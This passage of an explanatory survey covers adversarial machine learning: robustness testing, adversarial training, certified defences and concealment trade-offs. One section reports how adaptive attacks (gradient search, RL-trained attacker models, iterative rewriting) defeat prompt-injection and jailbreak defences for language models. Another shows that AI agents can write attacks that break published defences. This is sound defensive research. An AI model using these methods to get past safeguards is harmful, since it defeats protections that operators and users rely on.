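| Adversarial training | 47% | no lower | 0 points |

The denoiser won the 2017 contest in which random resizing came second. Its gradient was usable, but its inventors had generated their "white-box" attack using only the classifier, which made it a transfer attack. When Uesato and colleagues treated the denoiser and classifier as one network, an ordinary gradient attack reduced accuracy to zero.

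PixelDefend and JPEG compression hide the gradient. Against these, Uesato and colleagues used a method that shifts every pixel up or down at random, compares the resulting loss with the loss for the opposite shift, and averages many such comparisons to estimate the slope. Because the shifts are not infinitely small, the method can find a slope where the exact gradient is zero. On the adversarially trained model, only 0.2% of pictures had adversarial examples that this method found and the gradient attack missed. Two very different searches therefore produced nearly the same result, though both may have missed other adversarial examples.

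High obscurity harms the defender by making robustness hard to measure. Suppose the marketplace has two photo filters that both keep 60% accuracy in its tests. One is simple, and several kinds of attack give figures within a point or two of each other. The other rounds the pixels, transforms the picture at random and cleans it in 50 rounds, and only one slow attack works on it. The first filter's true robust accuracy is probably close to 60%, while the second's could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. The marketplace therefore cannot tell whether the second filter is better, or whether the next update improves or ruins it. An attacker does not need to estimate robust accuracy, because they can see that an attack worked when the gun appears on the site.

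This problem comes from components that make adversarial examples hard for everyone to find, including the system's owner. A secret key does not cause it by itself, because the marketplace has the key and can use it to attack its own system, as Google could with the Gmail model.

Such components also interfere with adversarial training, which has to find new adversarial examples throughout. Uesato and colleagues note that attacks without gradients are orders of magnitude less efficient than gradient attacks, so adversarial training would be impractical for a model with no usable gradient. This fits the results for thermometer encoding and k-Winners-Take-All, where weak attacks during training left the models vulnerable to stronger ones.

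### Defences for language models

The same dispute resumed when researchers began to defend language models against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A prompt injection is text, perhaps hidden in an email or web page, that diverts a model from the task its user set. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that defenders mostly tested against fixed lists of known attacks, or with standard attack programs not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues considered this worse than the testing done in image research a decade earlier.

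In one study, researchers attacked 12 defences, choosing for each the methods they thought most likely to work. One method follows gradients, another trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for success, and a third uses a language model to rewrite the most promising attempts over many rounds. The researchers also held an online contest with more than 500 participants.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
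|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | over 95% |
| RPO | Adds specially optimised wording to the prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreaks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on prompt injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | over 90% |
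| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Compares the model's actions with those in a hidden second run | 95% |

The success rate of a fixed list of attacks had been as low as 1% against the first two defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The rates in the table are not comparable with one another because Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's own test procedure.

The evaluation of MELON is a rare direct measurement of how much secrecy helps a defence. MELON runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless task. If the model takes the same action in both runs, injected text probably caused it. The method relies on the attacker not knowing about the replacement task. The attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge, so secrecy reduced the success rate by only 19 percentage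 points. The attacker could make repeated attempts in both cases, and secrecy might help more if the operator limited them.

The detector results are relevant to whether filters around a language model fail independently. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks got past both the model and the detectors, even when the defence combined several safeguards. However, their search received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which an operator would normally hide. In the contest, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time on a selected set of cases and the human participants 100%, but the human figure counts a case as a success if any participant succeeded.

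A defence can fail in this way even if its designers hide nothing. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a layered defence for language models that look up documents before answering. The first layer's detectors and thresholds are public, and the paper reports a similar failure under adaptive attack.

Some adaptive attacks achieve little. In *AgentDyn* (2026), attacks handwritten for each scenario succeeded 2.1% of the time against GPT-5-mini, 3.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.6% against GPT-5.1. The paper concludes that attacks now lag behind defences. This may hold for handwritten attacks, but *PIPETTE* (2026) points out that "adaptive" can mean either that the attacker knows how the defence works or that the attacker keeps improving the attack in response to the target's answers. The searches by Nasr and colleagues improved over many attempts, so low success rates for handwritten attacks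 don't show that such a search would also fail.

### What it costs to adapt

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy had worked on all 13 defences they studied. If that were still true, breaking each unusual defence would take time from one of the few experts able to do it.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can write attacks against specific defences. An agent receives a defence's code, and usually the paper that describes it, and must write a program that perturbs 1,000 pictures, each by no more than a fixed amount. The attack succeeds if it reduces the defence's accuracy to less than half its normal level. The benchmark contains 51 defences with their original research code and 24 that experts had rewritten as clean teaching exercises.

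The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defences. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real defences and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13%, although the two did about equally well on the exercises. These models are well over a year old, so the figures probably understate what agents can do today.

An earlier version of the study, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), shows where the agents got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of them on real code, got 31 of the 51 defences running in a usable form and obtained a gradient for 22. It carried out a one-step attack on 13 and a successful many-step attack on 11. The largest drop came in getting the code to run, before the agent reached the security problem. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of the TensorFlow programming library, because they kept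 calling functions that version lacked. Old, untidy code thus gave some protection, but only until agents became better programmers.

The attempts were cheap, costing an average of $0.51 per defence with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $3.74 with the most expensive model. At a success rate of 13%, $0.51 per attempt is about $4 for each real defence broken. Some of those defences already had published attacks, though giving the agent the relevant attack paper did not help it much.

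*Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents have since devised attack algorithms for language models that outperform more than 30 published ones. The agents did this mostly by recombining known ideas. A defence that relies on a shortage of expert attackers is therefore losing some of its value.

### The case for raising the cost

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reject extra computing time as a measure of robustness. If an attack takes one second against one defence and ten seconds against another, but succeeds equally often, they consider the two defences equally robust. Nasr and colleagues similarly distinguish a cipher that no existing computer could break from a defence that a cluster of processors can break in 24 hours.

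A defender can accept all of this and still want to make attacks harder. Robustness concerns the worst perturbation anyone could find, while the marketplace also cares how many guns appear on its site this month. Nasr and colleagues themselves call detectors a limited but useful component, useful because detectors block some unsophisticated attackers. In ordinary software security, a parallel case, *ExploitGym* (2026) tested whether AI agents could turn known software flaws into working attacks. With standard defences switched off, the best agent solved 157 of the tasks within two hours each. Switching the defences on reduced the success rate substantially, but not to zero.

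Some attacks on language models also take so many attempts that an operator has a good chance of noticing them. *PIPETTE* reports that the search attacks it tested can require hundreds of trials for a single task. Nasr and colleagues describe an older gradient method that uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to produce one short piece of text.

A higher cost protects a system for longer if attackers must pay it for every attack rather than only once. Suppose it takes $2,000 of an expert's time to work out how to beat the marketplace's filter, and each use of the attack then costs $1. A seller with one gun probably won't bother. A group that lists 1,000 guns pays only $3 for each, and if the expert publishes a program that carries out the attack, everyone else pays only $1 per use. If the filter instead forces each attacker to make hundreds of queries for every photograph,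 attackers still have to make those queries after the method is published.

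## Training and certifying models to resist attack

Adversarial training is the main defence that kept its claimed accuracy when researchers designed attacks to get around it. It does not rely on secrecy; the defender repeatedly attacks the model during training with a chosen range of perturbations and corrects its mistakes, so that fewer of these attacks succeed. Randomized smoothing adds a proof that no perturbation up to a certain size can change a given answer. Both methods reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, need far more computing power than an undefended model, and protect only against the kinds and sizes of perturbation the defender chose.

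### One step of adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that make the model's average error on the training pictures as small as possible. Adversarial training minimises the average error after the worst permitted perturbation of each picture:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖η‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + η, y) ]

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, which is to choose η so that the error rises. The minimum outside is the defender's problem, which is to choose θ so that the error falls anyway. The defender approximates the inner maximum with a gradient attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used ten attack steps of size α = 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. One training step then works roughly like this:

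1. Take a batch of pictures with their correct labels and add a random perturbation within the budget to each.
2. Compute the input gradient of the model's error at the perturbed pictures.
3. Move every colour value by α in the direction that increases the error, and cut back any change that now exceeds ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken ten steps.
5. Keep the perturbations fixed and adjust the parameters slightly, in the direction that lowers the error on the perturbed pictures.

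Suppose a colour value starts 3/255 above its original level and the gradient keeps pointing towards a brighter pixel. Steps of 2/255 increase the change to 5/255 and then to 7/255. The third step would take it to 9/255, so the defender cuts it back to the limit of 8/255. Once the model's parameters have changed, the worst perturbation may be different, so the defender has to search again.

Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that this repeated search, with a ten-step attack, makes a training step take nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Defenders can save computation by attacking less thoroughly, but a model trained on weak attacks may learn to resist only those. Researchers call this failure catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast training method that failed this way in half its runs. With a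 safeguard added, all four runs succeeded, and a small network reached 50.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Only a many-step method did better, and it used several times as much computation.

Adversarial training can also hide gradients by accident. *Auto-ART* (2026) mentions that this happens under some settings of TRADES, a popular variant that balances error on unmodified pictures against error on perturbed ones. An adversarially trained model therefore needs the same adaptive testing as any other defence.

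### The best results so far

RobustBench, a public benchmark, ranks defended models by accuracy under AutoAttack and also accepts results from adaptive attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 186 adversarially trained models in four of its rankings. The table gives the leading model in each ranking.

| Pictures and budget | Robust accuracy | Accuracy without attack | Best ordinary model, without attack |
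|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per colour value | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, overall length 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per colour value | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per colour value | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The newest of these models date from 2024, and at least one result outside the list is higher. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reached 71.0% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at the same budget of 4/255. They trained a network with one billion parameters on more than a billion images. To limit the computation, they trained mostly on shrunken images with a one-step attack, then finished with a short phase of full-size images and a three-step attack. In a test on a smaller network, shrinking the images cut the computation by 75% and lowered robust accuracy by only two percentage points.

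All four leading models in the table use MeanSparse, a step added to a network after adversarial training (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024). Whenever an internal signal comes close to its average over the training pictures, the network replaces it with that average. Amini and colleagues argue that small variations around the average carry little information about the picture but give an attacker something to exploit. On CIFAR-10, MeanSparse raised the record from 73.7%, set by Bartoldson and colleagues, to 75.3%.

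Near the average, the replaced signal is constant and passes no gradient. Rounding pixels looked like a strong defence for the same reason. AutoAttack includes a random search that needs no gradient, so the 1.6-point gain may well be real. But AutoAttack is not tailored to this step, so its result alone doesn't show whether the gain would survive an attack that is. The other 73.7 points do not depend on the step.

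Even a model with 71% robust accuracy is open to attack, because that figure is an average over pictures and the attacker can often choose the picture. Suppose a seller has a full copy of a filter with 62% robust accuracy and takes five photographs of the gun. If each photograph independently has a 62% chance of withstanding the attack, the chance that all five withstand it is 0.62⁵, or about 9%. Photographs of the same gun probably tend to withstand or fail together, so the real figure would be higher, but the seller still gains by trying several.

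### The limits of scale

Between 2017 and 2023, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255 rose from 44% to 71%. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training. They also had trouble reproducing some of the top results exactly.

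Bartoldson and colleagues studied the same question with 233 combinations of network and training set, adding up to 100 million artificial pictures from image generators. With perfect artificial pictures, their formula for the error after training is

L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. A larger network shrinks the first term and more pictures shrink the second, but E stays the same however large both become. They estimate that E corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

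Reaching human performance by scale alone is impractical. Their record model took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train, and they estimate that matching humans would take about 10³⁰, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. By their rule of thumb, training Llama 7B, an early language model from Meta, took about 4 × 10²² operations. Making a classifier moderately robust on tiny pictures in ten categories therefore took at least a fortieth as much computation.

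A fault in the test partly explains the remaining 10%. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 adversarial pictures that had fooled the record model and misclassified many of them. In some, the perturbation had made the object look convincingly like something else. Assuming people would classify all the other pictures correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the limit the formula predicts. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 pictures invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Without those pictures, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%.

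Three colleagues are a small sample, and the formula comes from one family of networks on one dataset. But the study exposes a problem with the definition of robustness, which requires the same answer for every change within the budget. For a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, a budget of 8/255 includes some changes that should alter the answer.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report accuracy with and without an attack, but not how accurate an ordinary model would have been. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same architecture where he could match them. The robust models were less accurate on unmodified pictures by an average of 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The gap to the best ordinary model of any kind was larger, but it combines the effect of adversarial training with the effects of different architectures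 and training data.

Robust models' loss of accuracy on unmodified pictures has shrunk over time. On ImageNet, robust models published in 2019 averaged 63% accuracy on these pictures, while those published in 2024 averaged 77%. In the CIFAR-10 ranking with a budget of 8/255, the most accurate model on unmodified pictures came within 4.3 points of the best ordinary model by blending a robust classifier with an ordinary one.

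Whether the price is worth paying depends on how common attacks are and how much damage they do. Suppose the marketplace can choose between an ordinary filter that is 99.5% accurate on normal photographs and always wrong on adversarial ones, and a robust filter that scores 93.6% and 75.3%. If a share a of all uploads is adversarial, the robust filter makes fewer mistakes only when

75.3 × a > 5.9 × (1 − a)

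which requires a to be above 7.3%. Few websites face attacks that often. But if missing an adversarial picture of a gun is 100 times as bad as a mistake on a normal photograph, the threshold falls to about 0.08%, or one upload in 1,300.

### A proof from random noise

Accuracy under AutoAttack is only an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy, but randomized smoothing gives a lower bound. RobustBench notes that defences using randomness often only make gradient attacks harder, except for those with provable guarantees, such as the 2019 version of randomized smoothing by Cohen and others.

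The defender trains a network to recognise noisy pictures. To classify a picture x, the system makes many copies, adds fresh random noise to every number in each copy, and returns the label that the network gives most often. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose the network labels a noisy copy "gun" with a probability of at least p, and p is above one half. Then no perturbation with an overall length below

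R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the system's answer. R is the certified radius. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function, which gives the number of standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve below which a share p of the curve lies. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64.

The proof works by imagining the worst possible network. The noisy copies form a cloud around x, and at least 90% of the cloud lies in the region that the network labels "gun". A perturbation of length r shifts the whole cloud by r. The shift does the most damage if the edge of the region is a flat wall at right angles to it, with "gun" on the near side and everything else beyond. To have 90% of the cloud on the near side, the wall must stand 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, at a distance of 0.64. After the shift, the share on the near side is

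Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a certain point. At r = 0.3, at least 75% of the copies still count as "gun". At r = 0.64, the centre of the cloud reaches the wall and the share falls to 50%, so the guarantee ends there. Any other shape of region leaves a larger share, whatever the network's parameters.

The noise supports a proof that holds even if the attacker knows σ, the parameters and the whole procedure. The picture and the network determine the probability of each label, and the proof limits how quickly any perturbation can change it. The system must still draw the noise after the picture arrives, so that the attacker can't tailor a perturbation to particular draws, but it has no long-term secret to protect or to replace after a leak. Nobody has proved a similar limit for random resizing, and attackers found perturbations that changed nearly every answer.

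The operator has to estimate p from a sample of noisy copies. To claim with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.9, the network must classify about 930 of 1,000 copies as "gun". Certifying a larger radius can take far more copies. At σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 1.23 if all 1,000 copies agree, and only 1.91 if all of 100,000 agree. Adding noise increases the radius only if the network still classifies the copies consistently enough. If doubling σ to 1 lowers p from 0.9 to 0.7, the radius shrinks from 0.64 to 0.52.

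A radius of 0.64 also allows only small changes when they are spread evenly across a picture. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, and changing them all equally reaches a length of 0.64 at about 3/255 each, whereas the usual test allows 8/255 each. An ImageNet picture has about 150,000 numbers, so the same length allows less than half of 1/255 each, which is too small for an ordinary image file to record.

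The accuracy that defenders can prove remains far below the accuracy that models keep under known attacks. Against perturbations up to a length of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the best version of CEAR, the smoothed ensemble, had a certified accuracy of 51%, while the leading model in RobustBench kept 87.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. The two figures come from different networks, and other certified methods may do better than CEAR. Some of the difference may come from adversarial examples that AutoAttack misses. The rest comes from the proof, which has to allow for a worse network than the one the defender trained.

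### Changes outside the budget

Robust accuracy and certificates apply only to perturbations within the limit. The seller in the marketplace may be able to rotate the gun, photograph it in odd lighting or put a sticker on it, and each of these changes thousands of pixels by far more than 8/255.

Some protection carries over from one kind of limit on the perturbation to another. Wang and colleagues trained their largest network only against limits on the change to each colour value. It still beat the best earlier model trained that way by 14 percentage points when they limited the overall length of the perturbation instead, and by 13 points when they limited the sum of all the changes.

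Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested images much further outside the perturbation budget. They used an image generator to search for pictures on which two of four ImageNet classifiers, with robust accuracies between 42% and 62%, confidently disagreed. For example, one might label a picture "lion" and the other "race car". The search used no gradients, so hidden gradients cannot explain what it found. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for a total of 1,008 pictures.

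Each classifier agreed with the participants about half the time, largely because of the design. The two classifiers always gave opposite answers, so exactly one of them matched each person's choice, and the average had to be 50%. The more informative results are that none of the four did noticeably better than the others, and that the majority view of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust models that had not been used to make the pictures. These agreed with a participant 67% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81% of the time. On pictures that the budget did not cover, robust models thus still make mistakes that people do not.

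The budget is hard to set for text and files. In a picture, a small numerical change usually doesn't change the meaning. In the listing "replica, not a working gun", deleting "not" reverses the meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. A limit on the number of changed words would therefore allow some changes that should alter the model's answer and exclude many that shouldn't. Similarly, malware authors can often add thousands of bytes to a file without affecting what it does.

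Training a model to resist attack is also harder for text than for images. The defender can shift a colour value by 2/255 in the direction of the gradient, but has to search among whole replacements for words because they can't be changed by small amounts. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are about 120 billion ways to replace two words in a text of 50, and most of them produce nonsense that no real attacker would send.

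### Training against public surrogates

A defender who can keep a model's parameters secret may not need protection against every perturbation. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) trains a model to resist only attacks built on models that anyone can download. It assumes that the defender blocks query attacks by other means and that the attacker cannot train a surrogate model.

The method uses a few public models as sources, builds adversarial examples on each with an ordinary gradient attack, and trains the private model on these examples and on normal images. The sources were trained in different ways. For CIFAR-10, one is an ordinary model, two are adversarially trained under different kinds of perturbation budget, and one can cope with blur, noise and similar damage. Because the adversarial examples do not depend on the model being trained, the defender can build them all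 in advance. The researchers estimate that 50 passes through the training data take about half as long as they would with adversarial training.

They tested the result against 264 attacks, each pairing one of 24 public models with one of 11 attack methods. The table shows accuracy under whichever attack lowered it most.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, worst transfer attack | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, worst transfer attack |
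|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

Under attack, PubDef models were 20 to 27 points more accurate than adversarially trained ones, and they lost less than two points of accuracy on ordinary inputs. The adversarially trained models had the same architecture, which makes the comparison fair but means they were not the strongest available. PubDef trained on only three or four of the 264 attacks, and the others lowered its accuracy by at most 7.6 points more than those did.

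An attacker who has PubDef's parameters can reduce its accuracy to 0%. Query attacks also work well against it. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 queries per picture reduced PubDef's accuracy to 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for the adversarially trained model. When Sitawarin and colleagues added a little random noise to every query, these accuracies rose to 75.6% and 76.5%. However, the noise lowered PubDef's accuracy on unattacked pictures to 92.6%, and an attacker with more queries could average out some of the noise.

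PubDef borrows its method from adversarial training, but it belongs with security through complexity, because it works only while the attacker has neither its parameters nor a good private surrogate. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a well-funded attacker could train such a surrogate. They also found the choice of sources critical. Accuracy under attack fell by 32 points without the source that copes with damaged pictures, and by 29 without one of the adversarially trained sources. If someone publishes a new kind of model that differs substantially from the existing ones, a PubDef model may be vulnerable to attacks built with it until its owner retrains. The tests also predate stronger transfer attacks such as OPS.

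In a side experiment, Sitawarin and colleagues compared a single model trained against four sources of attack with a random choice among four models, each trained against one source. When the defender chose among the four models with the best possible odds, and the attacker chose the source in the same way, accuracy averaged 73%. The single model scored at least 90% against each source.

### Robust models as surrogates

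Adversarial training can also help attackers, who can download a robust model and use it as a surrogate. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 image classifiers adversarially and compared them with ordinary versions of the same architectures. In the main test, they built attacks on four small architectures, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and tried them on eight larger ones. The table gives the targets' average accuracy, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

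| Surrogate | Ordinary target | Adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Robust surrogates make attacks somewhat more effective against ordinary models and much more effective against robust ones. Jiang and Chen found that the size of the effect on ordinary models depends on the budget used to train the surrogate. When the surrogates are robust, the robust model does worse than the ordinary one. A defender who tested only with ordinary surrogates would miss this and conclude that adversarial training had helped, since 48.1% is higher than 32.9%. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leads models to rely on similar features, which gives them a shared weakness. The pattern held across convolutional networks and vision transformers, and for attacks transferred from one type to the other.

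These figures do not show that adversarial training fails at what it is designed to do. The perturbation budget was 16/255, four times the 4/255 common in ImageNet tests, and robustness at 4/255 does not guarantee robustness at 16/255. The researchers also used free adversarial training, a variant that needs less computation because it updates the parameters and the perturbation from a single gradient calculation. Adversarially trained models are usually less accurate on unmodified pictures, so some of the mistakes reflected in the 13.2% figure may have nothing to do with the attack.

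### Deepfake detectors on unfamiliar data

Most tests of adversarial training use new pictures from the same collection as the training pictures, but a deployed model often has to handle other material. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) tested five detectors that decide whether a face is genuine or computer-made. They trained all five on a video collection called FaceForensics++, then attacked pictures from that collection and from Celeb-DF, whose makers used a different face-swapping method. The attacks had a budget of 9/255. The table shows the attack success rate, averaged over single-step FGSM, multi-step PGD, and FPBA, which also alters a picture's frequencies.

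| Training of the detector | Same data, same design as surrogate | Same data, different design | New data, same design | New data, different design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD examples from one surrogate | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| PGD examples from several surrogates | 16.1% | 14.4% | 55.7% | 54.1% |
| FPBA examples from several surrogates | 32.2% | 25.9% | 49.5% | 48.9% |
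| All three attacks, several surrogates | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

On familiar data, adversarial training cut the attack success rate sharply, and more varied examples usually helped. When both the data and the design differed, the gains almost disappeared. The best of nine training methods lowered the success rate from 55.8% to 48.9%, and four of the nine raised it. Those four included the most varied method, which did nearly perfectly on familiar data.

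The columns for familiar data overstate how well adversarial training worked. Serrano and colleagues call the first of them "white box", but they built all the attacks on ordinarily trained detectors and built no new ones against the retrained detectors. For a retrained detector, this is a transfer attack from the undefended version of the same detector. The training examples came from the same kind of source, so the attacks resembled those the detectors had already seen. A real white-box attack would probably have succeeded more often.

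The success rates in the columns for new data may overstate the effect of the attacks, because they count every attacked picture that the detector got wrong, including those it would have got wrong anyway. The detectors were already much weaker on Celeb-DF. Without any attack, an ordinary detector scored a random fake higher than a random genuine picture 95% of the time on FaceForensics++ but only 80% of the time on Celeb-DF. Adversarial training raised the Celeb-DF figure slightly, to between 82% and 83%, and barely changed the FaceForensics++ figure. It taught the detectors to keep giving the same answer when familiar pictures were slightly altered, which is of little use when the original answer was wrong.

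## When concealment is worth its cost

A defender with limited resources has to divide them between making a model robust and keeping attackers ignorant of it. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured the effects of both on the same models. They gathered 181 image classifiers, about half of them with a published defence, and tried nine transfer attacks. They ran each attack from both undefended and defended surrogate models, with perturbation budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table gives the average share of images that the target models misclassified.

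| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, undefended target | CIFAR-10, defended target | ImageNet, undefended target | ImageNet, defended target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 6.0% | 12.3% | 24.2% | 28.3% |
| Undefended | 77.4% | 14.8% | 57.4% | 30.0% |
| Defended | 25.3% | 20.4% | 31.3% | 32.3% |

Attackers did better when the surrogate matched the target. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, a defended surrogate raised the error rate by 8.1 percentage points and an undefended one by only 2.5. The surrogate did not need the same defence as the target, and its robustness made no consistent difference. An attacker therefore gains from knowing whether a model has a defence, so the owner may gain from keeping that secret.

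Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, found a similar pattern on ImageNet. LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks they tried, succeeded 87.39% of the time against an undefended model and 2.17% of the time against a model adversarially trained by a standard method in 2020. Switching to robust surrogates raised success against robust models by an average of 6.49 points, which is small compared with that drop.

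### A game with one hidden choice

Fenaux and colleagues treat the decision as a game. The defender deploys a defended or undefended model, the attacker picks a defended or undefended surrogate, and the attacker's payoff is the deployed model's error rate. These are the payoffs on ImageNet for VNI-FGSM, a many-step attack with momentum.

| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
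|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender's choice of model is public, the attacker tailors the attack to it. The error rate is then 58.16% for an undefended model and 36.41% for a defended one, so the defender deploys the defended model.

If the choice is secret, the defender can make it at random. Let q be the probability of deploying the undefended model. The expected error rate is

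30.01 + 28.15q if the attacker uses an undefended surrogate

36.41 − 1.57q if the attacker uses a defended surrogate

The attacker will use whichever surrogate gives the higher error rate, so the defender does best when the two rates are equal. They are equal at q = 6.40/29.72, or 21.53%, where the error rate is 36.07%. The same method gives the attacker's best mix, which uses the undefended surrogate 5.28% of the time.

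Hiding the choice therefore saves 0.34 points, while openly deploying a defended model instead of an undefended one saves 21.75. Fenaux and colleagues solved the game for all 18 pairs of attack and dataset. Concealment gained nothing in seven pairs and at most 1.04 points in the rest. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, concealment gained 0.18 points on ImageNet and nothing on CIFAR-10. By comparison, an open defence saves 25 points on ImageNet and 57 on CIFAR-10, based on the averages in the first table.

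Even the 0.34 points come mostly from the undefended model's lower error rate without an attack, rather than from deceiving the attacker. The defender includes the undefended model in the mix because its error rate against a defended surrogate is 34.84%, compared with 36.41% for the defended model. But its error rate is also lower without an attack, at 24.22% compared with 28.34%. The attack therefore adds 10.62 points to the undefended model's error rate and 8.07 to the defended model's. If the payoffs included only these added errors, the defended model would do better against both surrogates and the defender would have no reason to mix.

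The game hides only the answer to one yes-or-no question. Even in the public version, the attacker does not know the target's parameters, architecture or type of defence, and cannot query it. The study therefore does not measure the value of full secrecy, which can be far greater. PubDef, the model trained against public surrogates, is protected only by the secrecy of its parameters. Fenaux and colleagues expect a secret mixture of several defences to gain more than their two-way choice if attacks transfer poorly between the defences, but they did not test this.

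The payoffs also assume that every picture is adversarial. If only a share a of them is, and all mistakes cost the same, the defended ImageNet model makes fewer errors overall only when

21.75 × a > 4.12 × (1 − a)

which requires a to be above about 16%. An operator who faces few attacks could reasonably leave the model undefended.

### The case against robust models by default

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, make that argument for companies in general. (Raff also led the work on the Barrage of Random Transforms.) Their model compares an ordinary classifier of accuracy A with a robust one that is less accurate by z. A share p of all inputs is adversarial. They assume that every attack on the ordinary classifier succeeds, while the robust one makes no more mistakes on adversarial inputs than on normal ones.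 If all mistakes cost the same, the robust classifier is the better choice only when

z < p × A

If the undefended classifier is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacked, the robust classifier must be at least 94.05% accurate, a loss of no more than 0.95 percentage points. This margin is very small even though both assumptions favour robustness.

Concealment leaves even less. Suppose attacks on the ordinary classifier succeed only a share s of the time because the attacker lacks its parameters. The condition becomes

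z < p × (s − (1 − A))

Raff and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attackers. With s = 0.33, the robust classifier can give up only 0.28 points. If a company gets this protection just by not publishing its parameters, it has much less reason to use a robust classifier.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that all mistakes are equally costly. A borrower who receives a loan by mistake may pay it back, while a fraudster may already have moved the money abroad. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary mistake, the robust classifier can give up 14 points of accuracy and still be the better choice against an attacker who succeeds 33% of the time. Against an attacker who always succeeds, it can give up 48 points.

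Raff and colleagues also include the cost of training, which they estimate at 100 to more than 1,000 times that of an ordinary model. This seems high for current methods, since Bartoldson and colleagues calculated a ninefold increase per training step with a ten-step attack. But a company that retrains its model every quarter pays the extra cost each time.

A company may be able to defend itself more cheaply by requiring a credit card before anyone uses the service, adding rules written by people, or retraining often enough that old attacks stop working. It can also have experts check a random sample of the model's decisions, which puts an upper limit on p, the proportion of uploads that are attacks. If they examine 3,000 random uploads and find no attacks, the company can be about 95% confident that p is below 0.1%. This only holds if the experts can recognise attacks, and invisible perturbations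 are hard to recognise.

They consider white-box attacks impractical against most companies, because someone with that much access usually has an easier option. An intruder who could alter a patient's scan to hide a cancer could change the medical record instead. This reasoning fails when anyone can download the deployed model, as with Magika in Gmail, because the attacker then has the parameters without breaking into anything.

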